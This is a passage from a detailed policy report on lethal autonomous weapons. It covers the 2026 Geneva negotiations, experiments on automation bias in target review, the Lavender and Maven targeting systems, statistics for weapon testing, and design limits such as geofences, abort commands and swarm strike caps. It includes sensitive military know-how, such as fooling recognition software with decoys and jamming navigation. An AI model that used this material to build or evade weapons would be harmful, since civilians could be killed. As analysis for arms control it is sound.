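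The rule on mission parameters would have stopped a weapon from widening its own search area or adding new kinds of target. Israel objected that parameters could be lawfully updated within preset limits without human involvement at the time. China feared that the rule would require constant human control. Belgium thought it was too loose, because a manufacturer's employee might approve a change, and wanted approval to come from someone operating the weapon. The clause required authorisation only for substantial changes, so a munition could still have steered around a hill by itself. Deleting it leaves open whether a machine may change the conditions on which a commander based the original legal judgement.

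### The Review Conference of November 2026

In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch regrets that the weakened report does not fully reflect the progress made in the talks, but calls it a sufficient foundation for treaty negotiations. Austria also wanted to start negotiations, and warned that another mandate for discussion would not settle the issues left over from September. The report recommended only that the conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue.

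At the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a legally binding protocol to the CCW. The United States favoured voluntary norms, and Russia, which had earlier argued that existing law was enough, also raised procedural objections, according to Jurist. Under the compromise mandate for 2027 and 2028, the GGE must recommend whether the instrument it drafts should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The Swiss presidency called the mandate a "significant step forward", while Stop Killer Robots criticised it as diluted and said it delays a ban on anti-personnel systems.

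Both descriptions have some basis. The previous mandate was to formulate *elements* of an instrument and the new one is to draft the instrument, so states have moved a little closer to a set of rules. But they have postponed the decision that matters most to opponents of a treaty, who can still block it in 2028. Those opponents could also agree to detailed wording because they assume it will never bind them, which would make it poor evidence of what they would accept as law.

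Supporters of a treaty often cite the number of states on their side, but the published totals measure different things:

- **42 states** joined a statement that Brazil delivered in September 2025, which called the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations and declared them ready to begin (Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026)).
- **More than 70 states** had expressed readiness to negotiate on the basis of that text by August 2026, but only 66 of them were parties to the CCW, as Stop Killer Robots (2026) noted.
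- **98 states** supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one during the November conference, by the same coalition's count.
- **128 states** "reached consensus" on the September report, in the words of the Dutch foreign minister quoted in The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

The last figure is the convention's whole membership. It means that no party blocked the report, but it does not measure support for a treaty. Turkey joined the consensus while insisting that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. The 66 parties, just over half of the convention's members, are a better measure of firm support within it. They declared their readiness before the final cuts, so it is unclear how many would be satisfied with a treaty based on what was left.

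## Whether a person who approves or supervises attacks really controls them

Any instrument agreed in Geneva will protect civilians only if people can correct a weapon or targeting program that makes a mistake. All three views of human control assume that people can do this. Treaty supporters want someone who can stop an attack when circumstances change, Directive 3000.09 relies on the judgement of commanders and operators, and Amoroso and Tamburrini count on a person to act as a fail-safe.

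This assumption matters most for decision-support systems, because only a person's approval keeps them from being autonomous weapons. Such a system searches drone video, satellite images, intercepted calls and other data for signs of a target, then shows an officer a place or a name with a recommendation, which the officer can reject. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's memo *AI Decision Support Systems* warns that these systems can lead armed forces to misidentify targets even when a person remains formally in control.

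### Why reviewers miss mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. It can lead a reviewer to make an error of commission, such as approving a strike on a tractor because the software labels it a tank. It can also lead to an error of omission, such as overlooking a school beside a real tank because the software gave no warning.

More reliable software can make people less careful. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review of earlier experiments which found that people made significantly more of these errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An officer who has seen 200 correct proposals in a row has little reason to expect a mistake in the next one.

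Reviewers can also lose situational awareness, their understanding of what is going on around the target. An officer who sees only a cropped image and a label does not know that the lorry outside the mosque belongs to a baker, which a week of watching the village might have revealed. The officer may also have no other source to check. The software's target list can also narrow the choice so much that the reviewer is never shown other targets or the option of not striking (War on the Rocks, 2026).

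Time pressure makes both problems worse, because checking a proposal takes longer than accepting it. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that autonomy is most useful, and automation bias strongest, where decisions are fast or communications fail.

These numbers are invented for illustration. Software proposes 100 targets, and 10 of them are wrong. A reviewer with two minutes for each proposal rejects 3 of the wrong ones and approves everything else. The army then carries out 97 attacks, 7 of them on the wrong target. The other rows show what might happen if the reviewer had less or more time.

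| Time per proposal | Total reviewing time | Wrong proposals caught | Wrong attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 33 minutes | 1 | 9 |
| 2 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes | 3 | 7 |
| 10 minutes | 16 hours 40 minutes | 6 | 4 |

With two minutes per case, the review cuts the share of wrong attacks from 10 per cent to about 7 per cent. That is a useful reduction, but it falls far short of control over each attack. Ten minutes per case would keep one officer busy for two long days, and the extra time only helps if the officer has other evidence to check. If the software mistook a tractor for a tank and the officer sees the same blurred picture, ten minutes may be no better than two.

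More accurate software may not reduce the number of wrong attacks if the army uses it to attack more often. Suppose the error rate fell from 10 to 4 per cent, but the number of proposed attacks in the same period rose from 100 to 500. The number of wrong proposals would rise from 10 to 20, and a reviewer who still caught three in ten of them would let 14 through, up from seven.

### What experiments have found

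Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. (Michael Horowitz also oversaw the 2023 update of Directive 3000.09.) Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether a partly obscured aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice from what they believed was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right.

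Participants changed their answer after 23 per cent of the recommendations. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted chance of switching was 20 per cent among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent among those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. People who got every practice round right switched after 18 per cent of AI recommendations, compared with more than 25 per cent for people who got none right. These figures measure reliance rather than error, because they also count switches from a wrong answer to a right one.

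Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the original sample who were of similar age and had been to university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the answer themselves, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right; when it was wrong, the predicted rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

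Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that distrust was more common than automation bias. That figure is probably too high, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. Under the study's design, 236 cadets would have received AI advice in about 524 easier rounds, and the analysis covers 516. In many of the recorded rejections, the cadet may therefore have kept an answer that was already right.

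*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* reports a more worrying result, from an experiment closer to a real strike. Participants in a simulation had to tell enemy combatants from civilians, and a robot then gave unreliable advice on their choice. Their first choices were right about 70 per cent of the time, but their final choices only about 50 per cent, according to UC Merced's *Study: People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI*. Random guesses between the two options would have been right as often. The researchers had shown the participants pictures of civilians and of the aftermath of a drone strike, and interviews suggested that the participants took the task seriously.

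Israeli military personnel reacted differently. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), researchers built a replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 participants. Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, describes the results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). Participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from the software than when it came from human intelligence officers, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. More detailed information removed the difference. The researchers found no automation bias, although Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study.

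An Australian Army Research Centre project that put participants in realistic simulations of decisions about lethal force also suggests that people sometimes disregard the data an AI tool provides.

Studies disagree about automation bias, and differences in their participants may explain much of the disagreement. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task or knowledge of it. The evidence for the bias was much weaker when experts did tasks close to their own jobs. It would therefore be wrong to assume that every trained officer simply approves whatever the system recommends.

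However, the Israeli result does not show that officers can pick out the wrong targets, because the researchers compared how often people approved proposals from two sources. A suspicious reviewer might reject twenty of the 100 proposals in the illustration and still miss most of the ten wrong ones. The conditions also favoured careful review. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, too short for the complacency that may develop over months of mostly correct proposals. A reader commenting on *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026) wondered whether the Israeli participants behaved differently because they knew researchers were studying them.

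Advice from language models adds a further difficulty, because the same question can produce different answers. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites work in which models' decisions in a simulated crisis changed when researchers reworded the prompt or ran it again. In a wargame between the United States and China, models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. Most of this research tests the models rather than the officers who would read their advice. An officer who reads one confident answer cannot tell from it that a second run might have recommended the opposite. Running the question several times would reveal some of this instability, but it would not expose bad advice that a model gives every time.

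### Measuring a person's share in the outcome

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure how much a person contributes to what a system does. They use entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

Here Z is the final action, such as attacking or not attacking, and p(z) is the probability of each possibility. If an army attacks half of all vehicles at random, the uncertainty about any one vehicle is 1 bit, the maximum for two options. If it attacks all of them or none, the uncertainty is zero. The person's share is then:

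Resp(Z) = H(Z | automation) / H(Z)

The numerator is the uncertainty that remains about the action once an observer knows everything the automation detected, inferred and selected. The share is 0 if the observer can then predict the action perfectly, because the person has added nothing, and 1 if knowing the automation's output does not help predict the action at all.

To apply the formula to the earlier illustration, suppose the software examined 1,000 vehicles to find its 100 proposed targets. The reviewer rejects 3 of them and orders no attacks on the other 900 vehicles, so the army attacks 97 of the 1,000. If we don't know the software's labels, the uncertainty about whether the army will attack a particular vehicle is 0.459 bits. If we do, it is 0.019 bits, because the army spares every unlabelled vehicle and attacks nearly every labelled one. The reviewer's share is 0.019 / 0.459, or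 about 4 per cent, even though the reviewer approved all 97 attacks.

Douer and Meyer apply the formula to a simulated weapon that sorts objects into targets and non-targets. A person with separate information always makes the final decision. The person's share depends mainly on how well the person and the machine can each tell targets from similar objects. If the machine is more than twice as good as the person, the share falls below 20 per cent, and if it is more than three times as good, the share is close to zero. Douer and Meyer assume a rational operator who knows how good the machine is. Such an operator will mostly follow a machine that is better at the task, even without laziness or automation bias.

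Whether the operator must approve an attack or can only abort it also makes no difference in Douer and Meyer's model, because the same information leads to the same decision. The two could differ in practice, because a tired operator who does nothing prevents an attack that needs approval but allows one that proceeds unless aborted. The model leaves out time, so it cannot capture this difference.

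Operators have a larger share when they value the possible outcomes differently from the machine's designers. If the machine is three times as discerning as the operator, the operator's share is under 10 per cent when the operator and designers have similar preferences, but can reach 40 to 50 per cent when their preferences differ greatly. An officer who cares far more about avoiding civilian deaths than the software's designers did would have good reason to overrule the software more often.

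The formula measures how much a person changes the outcome, not whether the change is an improvement, so a person can have a high share without exercising good control. In the illustration, a reviewer who caught all ten wrong proposals and approved the rest would have a share of about 11 per cent, while one who decided each proposal by tossing a coin would have about 35 per cent.

A share near zero is still a useful warning. Douer and Meyer conclude that simply demanding a person in the loop can be "misleading and futile", and that people may end up there only to satisfy a regulation. For very capable machines, they see a choice between full autonomy and limited use. Supporters of the dignity argument would choose limits, since they want a person to make the decision even if a machine would make it more accurately. But the model also raises a problem for them, because someone who follows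 the machine almost every time hardly makes the decision in the sense they care about.

Having a choice does not guarantee influence over the outcome either. In the last trial of *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on overseeing drones, participants had up to seven seconds to choose among several actions. Some looked plausible, but all led to a crash.

### Patriot, Lavender and Maven

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks and classifies approaching objects. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in separate incidents, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the automated tracking and in the equipment that tells friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. The crews' organisation also routinely defaulted to the automated settings.

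It is harder to say how far the crews themselves showed automation bias. If their procedure was to rely on the machine, the mistake began with the people who set that procedure, and warning individual operators about bias would not have corrected it. The case is difficult to reconcile with any of the three views because most governments accept automatic fire under human supervision in air defence.

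Crews can also trust a machine too little. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

Israel has used two decision-support systems, Gospel and Lavender, to recommend targets and search databases of suspected combatants in Gaza. Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the first weeks of the war, according to a passage from *Black Box Warfare* that a reader quoted in a comment on Schneier's blog. The passage also cites reports that many operators approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. At that speed, one person could approve 37,000 targets in about 206 hours, compared with more than 6,000 hours at ten minutes each.

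Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike were probably wrong. In their view, Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept under their rules of engagement. An article in the legal journal JUSTICE gives the Israeli position that only a military commander can make the final decision to use force.

Even if Kahn and colleagues are right, the approvals may not have provided much control. A commander who accepts a lower level of confidence makes a human decision that affects thousands of people before any reviewer sees a name. To judge what the reviews added, outsiders would need to know how long reviewers spent on each case, what they could check, how often they rejected a proposal and how many approved targets were wrong.

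In the 2026 war against Iran, American forces used the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources and uses computer vision to help identify targets. *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, from the European think tank cep, notes that Maven sends proposed strikes through the chain of command for approval. Kahn and colleagues cite press reports that US Central Command relied heavily on Maven, that information reached senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and that this speed helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short time.

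Those reports show that Maven made targeting faster, but they don't show that people approved strikes carelessly, because software can save hours of searching without reducing the time an officer has to decide. Earlier figures do give some reason for concern. Before 2026, an American corps using Maven needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If the two handled similar numbers of targets, each target received about a hundredth as much human attention from the corps. Some of the work that people no longer did was probably clerical, but some of those 2,000 people may have noticed mistakes.

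Speed also matters when every target is lawful. Shereshevsky gives the example of human analysts who find 100 legitimate targets in a year and an AI system that finds 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year. IHL permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armies have often held back because they lacked the capacity to strike everything. Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany argue that decision-support systems remove this restraint. An officer could then approve each strike correctly without anyone deciding whether the total destruction was acceptable. Among other remedies, they propose presuming that a strike supported by such a system is unlawful if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold. They concede that defenders might respond by placing more soldiers among civilians.

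### When a person's involvement is effective

The research service of the German parliament considered a closely related question in Bundestag's *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), a paper on human control over lethal autonomous weapons that it completed on 6 November. A member of parliament had asked when a person's part in the decision amounts to control that is both effective in practice and sufficient in law. The paper sets out five criteria:

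- information about the system and an understanding of it
- predictability
- monitoring and the possibility of intervening
- effective means of intervention
- attribution of responsibility

A "reject" button is not enough to give the reviewer with 100 proposals real control. The reviewer can intervene, but someone who sees only a label lacks the information to know when to do so. A reviewer who does not know that the software confuses tractors with tanks on muddy ground also cannot predict its mistakes. Intervention is effective only if the rejection arrives in time and stops the strike, which is harder when communication links are lost or weapons operate in swarms, two cases the paper treats separately. If the reviewer had 20 seconds for each case, it would be unfair to hold that person responsible for a missed mistake.

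### What improves a reviewer's judgement

A better interface can help. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review which found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. For targeting, this favours showing an officer the original video and its date over adding a paragraph to explain the software's confidence level.

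In the Israeli experiments, more detailed information made participants as willing to accept the software's advice as a human analyst's. The researchers also report that explanations led to more thoughtful evaluations. Greater willingness to accept the advice is an improvement if the software deserves the trust. An army should test whether explanations lead its officers to reject more of the wrong proposals, because a persuasive explanation could also make them approve more proposals, whether right or wrong.

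A simpler measure is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Participants in the aircraft experiments did this, so those experiments may understate automation bias among officers who see the recommendation first. Deciding first doesn't fully prevent the bias, since participants in the drone-strike simulation also did so and still abandoned correct answers when the robot disagreed.

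West Point cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when they heard that the adviser, human or AI, had undergone extensive testing, but in only 4.6 per cent when they heard it was still in testing. In the comparable public sample, the two rates barely differed. This suggests that honest information about testing can help trained people decide when to rely on a system.

The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public, but this does not prove that the academy's teaching caused the difference. The cadets were better at the task from the start, with 77 per cent of their practice answers correct against 52 per cent for the public, and they took the survey in 2025, while the public took it in 2022. A difference remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and AI background, but selection for the academy could explain some of it. The nine-country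 results also suggest that a short introduction to AI might make people overconfident, although Horowitz and Kahn compared different people and did not train anyone.

There is much less evidence on workload. Participants in the nine-country experiment switched their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds could differ in both the time available and how much of the aircraft was hidden. Neither aircraft experiment tested how many cases a person can review in a shift before missing more mistakes. An army could test this by including proposals it knows are wrong in training exercises and varying the number of cases and the time for each. Without such results, it has little basis for assuming that an officer who reviews ten targets well can review a hundred as well.

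## Whether a weapon's effects can be predicted, tested and limited by design

Human reviewers miss some of a machine's mistakes, and nobody can correct a munition that has lost its data link. After that, its behavior depends on choices that engineers and commanders made before launch. An army that calls such a weapon controlled "by design" needs evidence of how it will behave, and limits that keep the damage small if that evidence is misleading.

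### Four properties and how to show them

States deleted the words "predictable", "reliable", "traceable" and "explainable" from their September report, but engineers still have to deal with the properties those words describe. The University of Nottingham's delegate defined them as four different properties, and a weapon can have one without the others.

Reliability is the "probability of correct function", according to the United Nations transcript of 3 September. For a loitering munition that attacks tanks, testers would measure how often the software labels vehicles correctly and how often the warhead and self-destruct mechanism each work as intended. They would need separate figures for different conditions. The software might label 99 per cent of vehicles correctly in dry daylight and 80 per cent in fog, and an average would mislead a commander in either condition.

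Predictability depends on what people can anticipate. Before each trial, testers could ask trained operators to write down what the munition will do when, for example, a combine harvester crosses its path, and then compare the answers with what happens. A munition that wrongly attacks one civilian vehicle in 200 is fairly reliable, but it is hard to predict if nobody knows which vehicles it will wrongly attack. Another munition might make far more mistakes, but only with snow-covered lorries, so a commander could use it quite safely when there is no snow.

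Traceability requires records that let people reconstruct what the weapon did. Britain explained that engineers also use the term for the history of the software and its data, and the logic that led to an output (United Nations). To test traceability, an army could give the records of a trial flight to investigators who did not watch it. They should be able to work out which image triggered the weapon's dive, which version of the software was running and what limits the commander had set.

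In January, Human Rights Watch asked states to restore a clause that required a weapon's effects to be explainable "to those responsible for their use". An explanation that only the software's developers can follow would not meet that requirement. Testers can check an explanation by changing the feature it cites. If the software's explanation for labelling a vehicle as a tank is its gun barrel, they can cover the barrel in the picture and run the software again. If the label stays the same, the explanation was wrong. France told the GGE that total explainability may be neither possible nor necessary for weapons that use machine learning.

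According to the United Nations transcript, Pakistan argued on 2 September that people must be able to anticipate a weapon's behaviour, and the weapon must behave that way consistently, because they have to judge an attack by its anticipated effects. Traceability and explainability serve a different purpose, which is to help investigators establish afterwards who was accountable. The United States replied that international humanitarian law contains no abstract duty to understand a weapon, and wanted to tie the testing clause to the rules on attacks. The disagreement may make little practical difference for a munition that picks its own targets, because a commander cannot weigh the expected civilian harm without some idea of how often the software misidentifies a civilian vehicle as a tank.

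### Predicting a system that learns

The chair had removed "adequately" from before "predictable" in the draft because some delegations found "adequately" ambiguous. Turkey objected that the new sentence, read literally, required "absolute predictability", which nobody could guarantee for any complex system, "human operated or otherwise". Pakistan was willing to add a qualifier but not to give up the requirement. Switzerland asked how an army could assess collateral damage if it could not predict a weapon's effects. Norway thought that nobody reading the sentence in good faith would take it to require certainty.

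Turkey is right that a learning system's individual outcomes cannot be predicted exactly. Gunners cannot predict exactly where a single shell will land either, but they know how widely a hundred shells will scatter and can plan an attack around that. A commander could use a learning system in the same way if its error rate were known and stable. However, the scatter of shells depends mostly on the gun, the ammunition and the weather, which gunners can measure, while the error rate of recognition software depends on everything in front of the camera, including anything the enemy has put there.

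"Learning system" can also refer to two kinds of software. Most recognition software learns from a collection of images, and its developers can then stop the learning and test the result. Other software keeps learning during a mission and may no longer behave like the version its developers tested, so the objection applies much more strongly to it.

### Why recognition fails in new conditions

Recognition software can pick up the wrong pattern from its training images, like the munition that learned to detect mud instead of armoured vehicles. 한겨레21 gives the hypothetical example of software that has learned to recognise riflemen as people holding something long and thin, and so might attack a civilian with an umbrella or crutch. Software trained to attack military lorries under snow might attack a civilian lorry under a white sheet.

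Distribution shift occurs when the data a system meets in use differ from its training data. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) illustrates the problem with a camera drone on a search-and-rescue mission, and warns that strong benchmark results do not necessarily carry over to such use. It cites recent tests in which even large models built for a specific field handled some kinds of shift better than others.

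Season and weather often change how a scene looks and how clearly an object stands out from its background, as *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) explains for cameras that watch for drones. The image collections used to train detectors for these cameras often cover bad weather and the seasons poorly, so an air-defence system that relied on such detectors could be at its weakest in a snowstorm. Artificial images can fill some of the gaps, especially when developers add a small number of real ones.

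Shuvo and Panth (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, study a task closer to what a munition must do. Their collection of drone images of military scenes does not reflect the range of real conditions, so they create greyscale, thermal, night-vision and obscured versions and test how detection software performs on them. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses early. But a simulated thermal image may lack things that a real thermal camera would pick up, such as the heat of a recently used tractor engine. A commander can therefore learn little from an error rate measured on such images about the error rate in a particular place and season.

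A weapon could also carry software that checks whether the scene still resembles the training data and aborts the attack if it does not. The distribution-shift study compares three tools for detecting such changes and measures both whether they succeed and how long they take. Speed matters because a check that needs thirty seconds of video would be too slow for a munition that starts its dive after ten. A sensitive check would also cause false alarms, and an enemy who learned what triggered it could use smoke or painted sheets to make the munitions abort.

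### What 300 clean trials can show

Suppose testers show the munition 300 civilian vehicles and it correctly ignores all of them. Its true error rate could still be above zero, because a munition that makes occasional mistakes may get through 300 trials by luck. If *p* is the chance of a mistake in each trial, the chance of *n* independent trials without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians look for the highest error rate that would still produce a clean record 5 per cent of the time:

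(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

With no errors in 300 trials, 3/*n* is 1 per cent, so the testers can say only, with 95 per cent confidence, that the error rate is below about 1 per cent. A munition that wrongly matches one civilian vehicle in 200 would pass the same test about 22 per cent of the time.

It takes about 600 trials without a mistake to support a claim that the error rate is below 0.5 per cent, 3,000 for below 0.1 per cent and 30,000 for below 0.01 per cent. A single mistake in the 300 trials would raise the upper limit on the error rate from 1 to about 1.6 per cent.

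The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and that they represent the conditions of use. Testers can easily break the first assumption by accident. If they photograph ten tractors thirty times each on one afternoon, and the software treats every picture of the same tractor alike, they have in effect run ten trials. Ten trials without an error support only the claim that the error rate is below about 26 per cent.

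Neither assumption holds in battle. The munition will encounter vehicles, weather and damage that the trials didn't include, and its errors will tend to cluster. Software that works well for most of the year may misidentify dozens of vehicles on one snowy morning. The enemy also controls some of the conditions and will repeat any tactic that works. If enemy soldiers discover that the software mistakes a plywood frame for a tank, they can build fifty frames, and some may end up next to a school.

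Delegates in Geneva accepted that testing should be realistic but disagreed about the wording. The draft had called for "realistic simulations". Russia preferred simulations "in the operational environment", while the ICRC proposed simulations that represent the expected environment as far as feasible. Ireland doubted that purely virtual tests would be enough. Utrecht University's delegate worried that, because the chair had deleted the word "variable", a state could test a weapon in a narrow range of places that did not match its actual use. The Stop Killer Robots coalition was more sceptical. It told the GGE in March that realistic simulations can only indicate how simpler, deterministic systems will behave (*Box IV*, 2026).

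The most representative test would be a real battle, but Brazil cautioned against any wording that might permit tests in real operations, and the chair did not want battlefields used for testing. Armies could get part of the benefit without the danger by flying the software over real terrain on an unarmed drone and having people check afterwards whether it labelled objects correctly. This would reveal mistakes involving local features such as tractors and mud. It would not show how an enemy will behave once the weapon is in use, so trials cannot remove all uncertainty.

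### Limits that cap the harm

Commanders can reduce the harm from a weapon's mistakes by shrinking its search area, even if they cannot reduce its error rate. In a hypothetical example, an army wants to send loitering munitions into an area with 400 evenly spread civilian vehicles, and the software wrongly matches 0.5 per cent of civilian vehicles with its target profile. On average, 400 × 0.005 = 2 civilian vehicles will match. If the commander cuts the search area to a quarter of its size, it will contain only 100 civilian vehicles, and the expected number of wrongful matches will fall to 0.5.

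| Search area | Civilian vehicles | Expected wrongful matches at 0.5% | Chance of at least one | Expected wrongful matches at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole area | 400 | 2 | 87% | 40 |
| Half | 200 | 1 | 63% | 20 |
| A quarter | 100 | 0.5 | 39% | 10 |

The fourth column assumes that mistakes are independent, and the last column shows what could happen if snow or a new kind of lorry raised the error rate to 10 per cent. A smaller area still helps at that rate, but ten wrongful matches in the smallest area would be a disaster. A cap on engagements limits wrongful strikes whatever the error rate. A loitering munition can strike only once, so a commander who releases three can hit at most three wrong vehicles, even if forty match. The cap does not limit deaths, however, because one of the three vehicles could be a full bus.

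The share of matches that are wrong also depends on the number of real targets. If the software classifies 99.5 per cent of the 400 civilian vehicles correctly, it will mistake about two of them for tanks. If there are only two real tanks among them and the software recognises both, about half of all matches will be wrong. A commander who expects few tanks therefore needs a lower error rate, or a smaller area, than one who faces a whole column.

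Searching for longer has a similar effect to searching a larger area, because new vehicles drive in. Munitions that circle for hours also scan the same vehicles repeatedly. If each scan carried an independent 0.5 per cent chance of a mistake, ten scans would raise the chance for each vehicle to almost 5 per cent, and the expected number of wrongful matches from 2 to about 20. The increase would be smaller in practice, because software that rejects a tractor once will probably reject it again from the same angle, but changes in light and angle could still cause a mistake.

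All these limits reduce military effectiveness. If ten tanks are in the area and the commander releases three munitions, at least seven tanks will escape. A search of a quarter of the area will miss whatever is in the rest. An army can make up for this with repeated short missions, each with a new decision by a commander, but that takes more staff and gives the enemy time to move.

### Boundaries and clocks

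Engineers can enforce an area limit with a geofence, but it works only if the munition's position estimate is accurate. Most such weapons would rely partly on satellite navigation, which an enemy can jam or fake. A munition two kilometres from its computed position could stay inside the programmed boundary and search the wrong village. Onboard motion sensors can take over when the signal fails, but their error grows with time. Designers can shrink the permitted area as the position estimate becomes less certain, and program the munition to stop if the uncertainty grows too large, but the army then loses coverage where jamming is heaviest.

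Even an accurate geofence limits only where the munition may go or strike. Fragments from the warhead can cross the boundary, so it has to lie some distance from the houses it is meant to protect. An enemy who works out where the boundary is can also park just outside the permitted strike area to avoid being struck.

Time limits are simpler, since an onboard timer needs no outside signal. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, uses the example of an archer to explain why time matters. A skilled archer waits for a lull in the wind before shooting, but has less control over the arrow the longer it flies and the more can change on the way. Shorter flights reduce this uncertainty, but an army then needs more munitions, or launch sites closer to the enemy, to keep watch over the same road.

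When its time limit expires, the munition still has a warhead and must fly back, destroy itself, or disarm and land. Flying back takes fuel and puts the people who recover it at risk. If it destroys itself in the air, debris falls on whatever is below. If it disarms and lands, an enemy or a child may find it. Self-destruct mechanisms also sometimes fail, and testers have to estimate their failure rate as they would any other error rate. Even if 300 mechanisms are tested without a failure, up to 1 per cent of all such mechanisms might still fail and leave live explosives behind.

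### Abort commands

An abort command lets people act on what they learn after launch, but only if it arrives in time. Testers should therefore measure the whole delay between a change on the ground and the munition turning away, including the time an operator needs to notice, for example, refugees on a screen and understand what their presence means for the attack. Operators also need to know when in the munition's dive it becomes too late to abort.

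The command also needs a radio link. Transmissions can reveal the operators' position, and an enemy who imitated the command could call off every attack. Cryptographic checks make imitation difficult, but they can cause the munition to reject a genuine command, for example if someone has loaded the wrong key.

Software on board a weapon can abort an attack without a communications link. Devitt gives the example of a child walking into a building after a weapon has been launched at it, and thinks the weapon should be able to break off the attack by itself. Such software has the same weaknesses as other recognition software and may not detect the child. But its mistakes are less dangerous than those of targeting software, because it can only prevent attacks. Designers can therefore set a low threshold for aborting and accept that the army will lose some lawful targets. A low threshold would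 be harder to justify on a ship's gun, where an unnecessary abort could let a missile through.

### When the link is lost

Designers have to decide in advance what a munition will do if jamming or terrain cuts it off from its operator, and each option has drawbacks.

| Action after the link is lost | Cost to the army | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Break off at once | A cheap jammer defeats the weapon | The self-destruct mechanism fails, or debris hits people |
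| Circle and wait, then break off | It uses fuel and may be shot down | The link returns, but the operator acts on old information |
| Attack only a target that a person has already approved | All other targets escape | The software follows the wrong vehicle, or civilians arrive |
| Keep searching within the original limits | Very little | Nobody can correct a wrongful match |

An army that expects constant jamming would prefer the last option, while civilians who live nearby would prefer the first. Devitt suggests basing the choice on the evidence available. A drone might normally identify a target using its own camera, an operator's judgement and separate intelligence. If communications fail, it has only the camera, which may not be enough to justify an attack, so it may have to withdraw.

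On this reasoning, a munition that needs an operator's confirmation while it has a link should not need less evidence after losing it. An army that wants the munition to keep searching without the link would have to show before launch that the camera alone is good enough for that place and those targets. That may be possible on the open sea or in an empty valley, but is much less likely near a town. Each mission's plan should therefore include the setting for what the munition does when it loses the link, and operators should know which setting is active. Otherwise, someone may assume that a munition has gone home when it is still searching.

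### Limits on swarms

A swarm is a group of drones that share information and divide tasks among themselves. Testing a swarm is harder than testing one drone because its behaviour depends on what all the members are doing. If each of twenty drones can be searching, attacking or out of contact, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible combinations, and testers can try only a tiny fraction of them.

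Sharing information can also spread mistakes. If one drone labels a school bus as a troop carrier and passes the label on, others may head for it without checking. Designers could require two drones to identify a target separately before either attacks. If their mistakes were independent, this would cut an error rate of 0.5 per cent to 0.0025 per cent. But drones with the same software will often make the same mistake, so the real gain could be small. Having the drones use different sensors or view the target from different sides would help more.

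If a swarm uses a shared count to cap its total number of strikes, the cap depends on the links between the drones. Suppose twenty drones may carry out five strikes in total, and jamming splits them into four groups that cannot contact one another. If each group's count still shows five strikes remaining, the swarm could carry out twenty. A safer design would permit only five of the drones to strike, once each, and would set this before launch by leaving the rest unarmed or locked. No drone would then need information about the others' strikes. The swarm would be less flexible, because one of the five may be shot down, or be far away when another drone finds a tank.

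### Frozen models

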